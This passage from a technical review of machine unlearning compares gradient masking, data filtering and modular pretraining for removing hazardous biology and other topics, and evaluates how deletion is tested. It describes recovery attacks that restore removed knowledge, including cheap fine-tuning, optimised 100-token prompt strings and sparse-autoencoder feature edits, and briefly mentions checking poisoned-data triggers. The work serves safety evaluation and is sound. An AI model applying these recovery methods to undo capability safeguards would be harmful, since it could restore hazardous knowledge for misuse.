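The proposed explanation is that labelled examples first create features in the reserved part of the model that help predict text on the topic. Those features are also active on unlabelled text about the topic, where they already reduce the error, so the other weights have little left to learn from it. Suppose the ordinary weights alone would give the correct next token a probability of 20%, and the reserved features raise this to 90%. The gradient on the token's score is proportional to the remaining error,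 so it falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

This works only if the reserved part is active when the model processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which gives the labelled topic its own expert and sends everything else through another. DEMix removed the topic only when every example had a label, because unlabelled examples never reached the expert the researchers later deleted. Absorption can also extend well beyond the labelled material. When the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single entry in a model's activations, the words most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

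Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model retains from unlabelled material after deletion. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and hid some of the Spanish labels. In one run, the 64-million-parameter model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second token count to the first *leakage*, and here it was about 0.7%. In this model it stayed below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from any example the filter misses.

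Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though the range is narrow. The leakage figures may be too low, because deletion can make a model assign almost no probability to some tokens, which inflates the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not in the leakage measurements.

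Shilov and colleagues' evidence about the mechanism is mixed. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much stronger updates from unlabelled Spanish than from English, as absorption predicts. But the ordinary weights received updates of similar strength from both languages. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their strength, but they did not test this.

### Leaving the data out

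The simpler alternative is to filter the topic out of the training data. If the filter catches every example, training on the remaining data produces the retrained reference for concept removal. If it misses some, the model may still learn the topic from them, as in Goel and colleagues' tests with undiscovered poison.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter searches each document for terms from a list on hazardous biology. Documents with at least two of the terms go to a small trained classifier, which selects the ones to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

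A model can do well on the WMDP biology questions without knowing biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together and has to give the right answer the highest probability. The models trained on filtered data scored about as well as guessing on this version, and they showed no visible loss of general ability.

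The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, though the same training quickly undid circuit breakers.

Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens to remove medical knowledge while keeping the related subject of biology. A classifier marks the medical tokens. Training ignores the loss on them and, in one version, also replaces them with a placeholder. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, token filtering harmed knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model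 needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the loss on medical text of the model trained with placeholders, and about 1/30 to match that of the document-filtered model. Loss may overstate how much knowledge was removed when a method never trains on medical tokens, but the filtered models also scored close to guessing on two medical exams.

Rathi and Radford also report that a poor classifier can still be effective if the developer sets it to flag more text and trains with enough computation. This weakens the argument that imperfect labels call for gradient masking.

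### Masking compared with filtering

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters on the Wikipedia task. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted them into computation. In ordinary training, loss falls with computation $C$ roughly as $\ell=aC^{-\beta}$. If the ordinary model ends at loss $\ell_0$ and another model at $\ell$, the *compute penalty* is

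$$1-\left(\frac{\ell}{\ell_0}\right)^{-1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ set to an invented value of 0.1, a loss 10% higher than the ordinary model's gives a penalty of 61%, meaning that the ordinary model could have reached that loss with 39% of its computation. The penalty should be high on biology and low elsewhere. The last column gives the number of further training steps needed to bring performance on biology back to the ordinary model's level.

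| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on nearby subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filters improve general knowledge because the model trains on other articles during the freed steps. RMU, applied to the ordinary model after training, lasted only 50 steps in the same relearning test.

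Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers the better trade-off because it forgets more biology at any given loss on other subjects. But they compare a finished SGTM model with filtered models partway through training, and a developer would normally release a finished model. Compared with the finished weak-filter model, SGTM lost somewhat more biology and took 25 more steps to relearn it, but it also lost much more medicine and chemistry. Absorption is a likely reason, because a reserved part that absorbs unlabelled biology may absorb related medicine too.

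SGTM's small advantage in relearning may also come from its slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the weak-filter model early, so that its loss on general knowledge was about the same as SGTM's, the two models relearned biology in about the same number of steps.

With labels as good as Wikipedia's, filtering out the biology articles looks like the better choice. The case for SGTM is stronger when many labels are missing. In the bilingual test, leaving even 1% of the Spanish unlabelled noticeably weakened filtering, while SGTM stayed close to the results of a perfect filter. But SGTM's loss on English was only about as low as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

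SGTM is also meant to produce two models from one training run, a full version for approved users and a version without the reserved weights for everyone else. With the settings in the table, though, the full version was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%, because so few weights could learn from labelled articles. A larger reserved part and looser masking cut that penalty to 30%, but deleting the reserved weights then removed less biology knowledge, and the penalty after deletion was 88%.

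### Larger models and several topics

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models of up to five billion parameters and to four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each topic beside every feed-forward layer. Text on a topic always updates that topic's module, and in the main experiment it also updates the shared weights half the time. To remove a topic, the developer switches off its module.

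The four modules can each be turned on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five versions that Roland and colleagues compared would take five times as much computation. At 800 million parameters, GRAM closely matched the filtered models in the knowledge it kept and removed.

They also tested a simpler method, which trains the main model without the four topics and then trains a small add-on for each topic. It did about as well as GRAM when all the text had labels but, unlike GRAM, got worse when several add-ons were active together.

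When only half the text had labels, GRAM removed more than filtering did. Without its modules, the GRAM model had the same loss on the removed topics as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, while the filtered model matched an ordinary model after 85%. This supports the case for absorption in a larger model, but a model at 60% still predicts text on those topics fairly well. Some of that skill comes from general language ability, which no deletion should remove.

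As models grew from 50 million to five billion parameters, the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened on the removed topics, and GRAM stayed close to the filtered models. The evidence is weaker for the largest models because Roland and colleagues trained each model of two billion parameters or more only once. Their relearning test used about half a million tokens per topic, far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They have not tested GRAM at the scale of frontier models or in a commercial product, and they don't know how later training, such as training to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

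Frontier developers filter their training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited public statements from several of them, but none of the developers gave precise details of what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result.

### What planning ahead cannot prevent

The developer has to choose the topics before training. If someone discovers a new hazard or withdraws an ordinary record afterwards, there is no reserved part of the model to delete. The method suits subjects that a developer can foresee, such as virology, much better than individual requests for erasure.

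Filtering also suits knowledge better than behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful replies. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge.

Users can supply the missing material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstract, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to also be vulnerable to material supplied in the prompt.

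Anyone who has the weights and suitable text can also teach the model the topic again, and the computation costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering harmed predictions about viruses more in the larger models, though most of the harm was to predictions about one family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size but was only $47 to $79 even for the largest. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this fine-tuning took less than half a percent of the computation used in the original training.

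Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had the right text. Finding that text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble. This obstacle is smaller for viral proteins because their sequences are already in public databases.

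## What evidence favours one form of deletion over another

A developer can test a deletion in several ways, and the results often conflict. A model may refuse every question about a subject and still relearn it within minutes. Each test is informative for some goals and misleading for others, so a developer has to choose the tests along with the form of deletion.

### Failing to answer

The simplest test is to question the model about the deleted material and count its correct answers. This suits a developer who only wants to keep the material from users, though it covers only the prompts the tester tried. It is insufficient for any other goal, because a model can pass while retaining what it learned.

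In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied seven deletion methods to one class of images in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, but let each method change only the last layer. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 94% to almost zero every time, while accuracy on the other classes stayed above 93%. The last layer has one list of weights for each class and picks the class whose weights best match the image's features, so turning one class's weights away from that class's features is enough to stop the model from ever choosing it.

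A language model's answers can be scored in many ways, and some reflect the model's knowledge better than others. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics on versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, 30 trained on facts about some of TOFU's invented authors and 30 trained without those facts. A metric's *faithfulness* is the chance that it scores a random model from the first group above a random model from the second, so a useless metric would get 0.5.

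They also started with about 400 models that had gone through deletion and, for each metric, kept those that counted as successful by that metric. They then rounded the models' weights or trained the models again on the deleted facts. The relearning score is the metric's rise for the retrained reference divided by its rise for the unlearned model, capped at 1. For example, a rise of 0.3 for the reference and 0.6 for the unlearned model gives a score of 0.5.

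| Metric | Faithfulness | Stability under rounding | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength did best overall. It measures how little of an answer's opening a model needs to complete the rest. Word overlap is common in published evaluations but was among the less faithful metrics. The last two columns are harder to interpret because they depend on the deletion methods as well as the metric. If most methods only hid the facts, the facts would return quickly under any metric. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same two kinds of check to metrics for models that process both images and text.

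### Distance from the retrained reference

Untraining aims to match the retrained reference as closely as possible, so a method can fail by forgetting too much. When Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, the reference scored 0.31 on a scale where higher scores mean less memorization. SimNPO scored 0.32. Gradient difference scored 0.97, but its privacy score was 0.003 out of 1 because its behaviour on the forget set was so unlike the reference's.

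Dorna and colleagues' overall ranking rewards excess forgetting. It averages scores for forgetting, privacy and utility, and the reference model gets only 0.58 because its forgetting score is low. A model that forgets more could therefore rank above the reference it is supposed to match. SimNPO ranked first, although Li, Wang and colleagues had found that it forgot far too little on the same benchmark with a larger model. Dorna and colleagues also found that other ways of combining the scores produced very different rankings.

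Yoon and colleagues ask researchers who claim to have deleted data to name a reference model and explain how they made it. They also ask them to compare general performance after deletion with that of the reference, since deletion should not suppress an ability that the reference has.

The reference model should also repeat the original order of training. Yu and colleagues found that training order affects whether deletion moves probability to paraphrases of the deleted answer or to different content. They measure distance as the average squared difference between two models' predictions on a test set. Their impossibility result covers only methods that rely on gradients from the forget set, but not methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training or carry a certificate.

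Closeness to a retrained model is the wrong measure for a developer who only wants to keep a fact secret, because the retrained model may have learned the fact from another document. It is also the wrong measure for removing a concept if the retrained model was trained on other examples of that concept.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a suitable test of untraining because it checks for traces of particular examples. But researchers often report an average over many examples, which can hide severe leakage about a few. Suppose an attack is always right about ten of 1,000 withdrawn records and guesses at random on the rest. Its average accuracy is 50.5%, which looks harmless even though the attack exposes those ten records.

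*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that attacks tailored to each example were significantly stronger than the usual attacks, which treat every example the same way and so made deletion look more private than it was in both image and language models. The paper also found that deletion can worsen privacy for people whose data remains. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) also calls for judging each record separately.

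According to *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), a record that is safe from membership inference today may become exposed when other people withdraw their data. For instance, two nearly identical records may protect each other from the attack, because the model behaves much the same with or without either one. If one person withdraws theirs, the other record becomes the model's only source for what it learned from both. An attacker could expose a particular person by choosing which other records to withdraw. An operator therefore can't refuse a deletion request just because an attack on the record currently fails.

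Membership inference is the wrong test of whether a dangerous ability has been removed, because the model may have learned the subject from documents outside the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an attack on those other documents might succeed, which would reveal that the model retains the concept. The developer would learn more by testing the ability directly.

### Abilities beyond the forget set

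Yoon and colleagues want evaluations to test derived capabilities, using tasks that the forget set does not contain but may have helped the model learn. In their example of mathematical reasoning copied from a competitor, the tasks would be unfamiliar problems. For poisoned data, the test would check whether the hidden trigger still works. An ordinary utility test instead checks that deletion has not damaged the model.

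These tests also need a reference model, retrained without the copied data. Suppose the original model solves 70% of the unfamiliar problems, the reference solves 55%, and the model after deletion solves 68%. The copied data contributed 15 percentage points, and deletion removed only two. If the reference had solved 69%, the data would have contributed one point, and 68% after deletion would be about right.

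For a hazardous subject, held-out tasks are more informative than questions taken from the forget set, because the developer wants to remove the ability to solve new problems. But a low score may also come from general damage to the model, so the developer should check related harmless tasks. For one person's phone number, held-out tasks are not very informative, because hardly any other ability depends on the number.

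### When recovery proves that deletion failed

Recovery tests alter a model or its input and check whether the deleted material returns. Relearning is the best known, but a tester can also train a new classifier on the model's activations, search for an unusual prompt that elicits the material, or edit the activations directly. A successful recovery suggests that the model still contained the material but doesn't prove it, because the test itself may have supplied the missing information, or a model that never had the material might respond in the same way.

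Gao and colleagues froze their image classifiers and trained a new last layer on all the classes, including the forgotten one. After random relabelling on CIFAR-10, the new layer correctly classified 92% of images from the forgotten class. A model retrained without that class reached 77% in the same test, so a high score doesn't by itself show that deletion failed. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model reached 85%, higher than the original model's 75%. Features learned from other classes were good enough to recognise the missing one once the new layer had been trained on labelled examples.

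Comparing scores with those of a retrained model changes the verdict on some methods. SCRUB's 75% on CIFAR-10 is slightly below the retrained model's score, so it is no evidence that knowledge remained. Random relabelling scores 15 points above the retrained model, which is much better evidence that knowledge remained. Gao and colleagues count scores below the retrained model's as an improvement and propose a method that achieves them. But for untraining, such a score means that the method has removed too much, and even concept removal requires only that the model match one that never saw the class.

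In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to restore deleted classes from inside the network. They took an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a broad collection of photographs, and fine-tuned one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then used 12 methods to delete birds from the first model and gas pumps from the second.

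They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each deleted class, they picked the features that best predicted it, 20 for birds and 40 for gas pumps. They then ran each test image through both the original and the unlearned model and changed these features in the unlearned model. If feature $j$ has the value $a_j$ in the original model and $b_j$ in the unlearned one, its new value is

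$$(1-\alpha)\,b_j+\alpha\,a_j.$$

The unlearned model's remaining layers then processed the edited activations. If the model now recognised the bird, Jang and colleagues concluded that the deletion had only suppressed the class.

The table shows accuracy on the deleted class after restoration at layers 8, 9 and 10. Before restoration, accuracy was 6% for SCRUB on birds and 0% in every other case shown. L1-Sparse fine-tunes the model while pushing many weights towards zero, and EU-K resets some layers and retrains them.

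| Method | Birds, layers 8 / 9 / 10 | Gas pumps, layers 8 / 9 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the pretrained checkpoint | 96% / 100% / 99% | 43% / 85% / 99% |
| L1-Sparse | 98% / 99% / 99% | 85% / 91% / 97% |
| SalUn | 63% / 73% / 96% | 33% / 97% / 100% |
| SCRUB | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0% / 1% / 96% |
| EU-K | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

Eight of the 12 methods, including retraining, reached more than 80% at one or more layers on both datasets. Jang and colleagues conclude that even retraining leaves features from pretraining in place and so falls short of deletion.

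If the goal was to untrain the CIFAR-10 photographs, recovery does not show that unlearning failed. The retrained model never used CIFAR-10's birds, so it meets that goal by definition, yet it "recovered" almost perfectly. Testing whether the concept of a bird was removed would require a different reference model, pretrained without birds, because this one's pretraining data contained them.

The intervention also adds a lot of information, because it uses feature values that the original model computed on the same photograph the unlearned model has to classify. Jang and colleagues set $\alpha=10$, which far overshoots the original values. If a feature was 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one, the edit sets it to 15.5, whereas $\alpha=1$ would restore it to 2. The retrained model had also never trained on an image labelled "bird", so it probably had no stored link between those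 features and that label. The amplified features may simply have ruled out the other nine classes.

A fair test therefore applies the same intervention to the reference. If $T$ is the intervention, $f_U$ the unlearned model and $f_R$ the reference, the relevant figure is

$$\text{excess recovery}=\mathrm{Acc}(T(f_U))-\mathrm{Acc}(T(f_R)).$$

This extends Siddiqui and colleagues' standard for relearning to other kinds of intervention. For birds at layer 9, SCRUB's excess is only 0.4 points and SalUn's is −27. Neither result is evidence of failure, but with the reference at almost 100%, the test could hardly have detected any. For gas pumps at layer 8, L1-Sparse's excess is 41 points, while every other method is below the reference. This is some evidence against L1-Sparse, although it comes from only one class.

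Failure to recover is also ambiguous. EU-K's zero recovery may mean that the features are gone, or only that its retrained layers no longer use them in the form the original model did. In the second case, the information could still be in an earlier layer that EU-K did not reset.

Prompts can supply information too. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines an attack that searches for a 100-token string to put before every question. Each token is one of about 32,000, so the string can carry $100\times\log_2 32{,}000$, or roughly 1,500 bits. The attack raised accuracy to about 55% on almost 1,300 four-option questions from WMDP, and encoding that many answers takes about $1{,}300\times2\times0.55=1{,}430$ bits. The string could therefore hold the answers in principle, but this is unlikely because the search used fewer than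 ten questions and had no access to the other answers.

Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology answers, used that model and seven questions to search for a string, and gave the string to the ordinary version of the model. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although nobody had deleted anything from the model. Whether the string supplied facts or just made the model better at multiple-choice questions, a similar rise after deletion would not prove that deleted knowledge had returned.

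Further training has a related problem. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. The model then did significantly better on held-out questions, which they describe as being about different people, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. Deeb and Roger's relearning test requires that learning some facts doesn't help a model answer questions about the others, and invented facts may not meet this condition even when they look unrelated.

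The answer format also affects how much an attack recovers. After deletion, the 100-token attack restored nearly all of the original accuracy when Feng and colleagues checked only the most probable answer letter, but it helped little when the model had to write out an answer. A developer worried about users who ask for explanations should therefore test written explanations.

Rounding the weights uses no data, so it adds no information to the model. If a deleted phone number reappears after rounding, the number must have come from the weights.

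### Leaks in a reasoning trace

A reasoning model may stop giving a deleted fact in its answers while still writing it in its reasoning trace. Researchers sometimes subtract the answers' leak rate from the traces' leak rate and treat a positive gap as a sign of hidden memory. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested this inference in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*.

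Researchers taught DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, facts about 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase. In the training examples, the reasoning traces restated the author's biography. The researchers then applied negative preference optimisation (NPO) to the answers but not the traces. They gave the model the first six words of each phrase and checked both the trace and the answer for the whole phrase.

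Before deletion, every answer contained the phrase. Afterwards, 60% of the answers and 83% of the traces did. In 12 of the 14 cases where only the trace contained the phrase, the answer repeated the opening words and stopped.

They then kept the weights fixed and replaced the model's own trace with a short sentence that did not contain the phrase. The share of answers with the phrase fell to 37%, and with an empty trace it fell to 20%. But when they repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the gap was +0.18 and the replacement instead raised the share from 68% to 100%. The score evidently depended on the text before the answer as well as what the weights held.

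With a Llama version of the model, the gap was −0.92. Deletion had failed completely, and every answer still contained the phrase. However, more than half of the responses lacked the marker that closes a trace, so the scoring program counted them entirely as answer. Counting them entirely as trace would have changed the gap to +0.92.

Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that a positive gap neither proves nor rules out hidden memory. They suggest that the model may be echoing a template from training, since NPO never acted on the traces. This is a fair objection to the gap as a measure, but the leaks are still evidence of hidden memory. In one trace, the model wrote an invented novelist's birthplace and date of birth, which were not in the prompt. The template it was echoing contained those facts, so the weights must still have held them.

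A tester should therefore report leaks in the trace and in the answer separately, and check that the markers are where the scoring program expects them. Li, Fan and Zhuang also recommend a second run with a fixed trace, which takes one extra generation per prompt. Their experiments were small and used a deletion method that ignores traces, so methods such as R²MU still need the same check.

### Agreement with a known storage location

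Researchers can compare the weights a method changed with the weights that stored the material only if they controlled where the model stored it, as in LACUNA. A good match shows that the method changed the right weights, but those weights may still hold the information. A poor match suggests that other weights are masking the information.

The test is unsuitable for proving deletion from an ordinary model, because nobody knows where the information is stored. Removing the features that Jang and colleagues found lowered accuracy on the chosen class by 83 to 99 points, so the original model clearly relied on them, but the same information may also exist elsewhere in the model. Jang and colleagues also cite work in which sparse autoencoders found features in networks with random weights.

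### Conditions and evidence for each form

The four forms overlap, so a developer may need evidence from more than one row.

| Form | Conditions that call for it | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Users can only send prompts, and the aim is to stop disclosure | Across many samples and rewordings, the material appears no more often than chance or the permitted level | Another wording, language or format brings it back, or the operator has a duty to remove the data's influence |
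| Robust | Other people can fine-tune, round or edit the weights | After the same changes, the model recovers no more than a suitable reference | It recovers more or faster than the reference, or teaching the material again is so easy that deletion hardly delays anyone |
| Model-family-specific | The structure allows an exact calculation, or gives a method an easy way to hide the material | A proof covers the procedure, or tests of the structure's particular routes find no excess recovery | The proof's assumptions do not hold, or a general method does as well on the same tests |
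| Mechanistic | Researchers know where the material is, and little else depends on those weights | Changing those weights resists recovery better than changing an equally large random set | Random weights do as well, the material returns, or the change damages what should stay |

The third row leaves out high routing stability on retained inputs because it can't show whether an expert still holds the deleted material. For the fourth row, a localisation score is not enough without a recovery test and a random control.

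When an operator deletes one patient's row from a tree ensemble, the goal is untraining, so the reference is an ensemble trained without that patient. If the model is a random forest of the kind Brophy and Lowd designed, the operator can use their exact deletion procedure. The evidence for it is their proof and checks that the software implements the procedure correctly. For example, the operator could run deletion and retraining many times on a small dataset and compare how often each possible tree appears under the two methods.

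If a membership inference attack fails before deletion, that is not a reason to keep the record, because later withdrawals could expose it. Exact deletion needs no relearning test, because the resulting forest has the same distribution as one retrained without the record.

The choice would be wrong if the forest had not stored the necessary counts or if the ensemble used *boosting*. In boosting, each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so removing one patient can affect every later tree. Brophy and Lowd's proof does not cover boosting. In either case, retraining may be the simplest option, particularly for a small hospital dataset.

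A dense language model that people use through a company's service may contain one person's phone number. If the person only wants the company to stop disclosing the number, behavioural deletion is the natural choice. The company can suppress the number in the model and add a filter.

The test should sample many answers to many prompts, including prompts where a user supplies most of the digits or asks the model to confirm a guess. A reference model matters less here, because a model that wasn't trained on a particular ten-digit number is very unlikely to produce it. If the company can read the model's probabilities, it can also rank the real phone number against 9,999 random ones with the same format and area code, since the model might infer the area code from the person's city. A model with no other information about the number would rank it first about once in 10,000 tries.

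The number appearing in even one sampled answer would count against this choice. The choice fails if the person has a right to have the data erased, because the weights may still hold the number and the filter may need its own copy. If customers can fine-tune the model, the company needs robust deletion. Mechanistic deletion has little support here, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores the number. Boglioni and colleagues tested it on phone numbers and found that, even with the right location, it resisted attack no better than SimNPO.

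For a hazardous subject in a model with public weights, the goal is concept removal that survives further training. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and co-authors in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training the model on five examples from the retain set then raised its accuracy to 62.4%. Five examples could not have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the weights.

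The best-supported option is to plan before training, either by filtering the subject out of the training data or by confining it to weights that the developer removes before release. For an existing model, the developer can try a robust method such as RepSelect or distillation into a fresh model. If the model is a mixture of experts or writes reasoning traces, the tests should also cover the experts or the traces.

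To justify the choice, the developer should run the same relearning attacks on the released model and on a reference model trained without the subject, then check whether the released model relearns the subject faster. If a full-size reference model is too expensive, a smaller pair of models can give some guidance. The tests should include written answers to new problems as well as multiple-choice questions, and should check that the model can still handle related harmless subjects.

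If the model recovered the deleted knowledge faster than the reference, that would count against the deletion. The case for releasing the model's weights would also be weaker if anyone could find suitable text and teach it the subject again, as Maiwald and colleagues did with viral proteins for less than $80 of computing. Even perfect removal would then protect against little more than casual misuse. The developer can still keep the weights private, which limits users to prompts and allows filters and monitoring to work.
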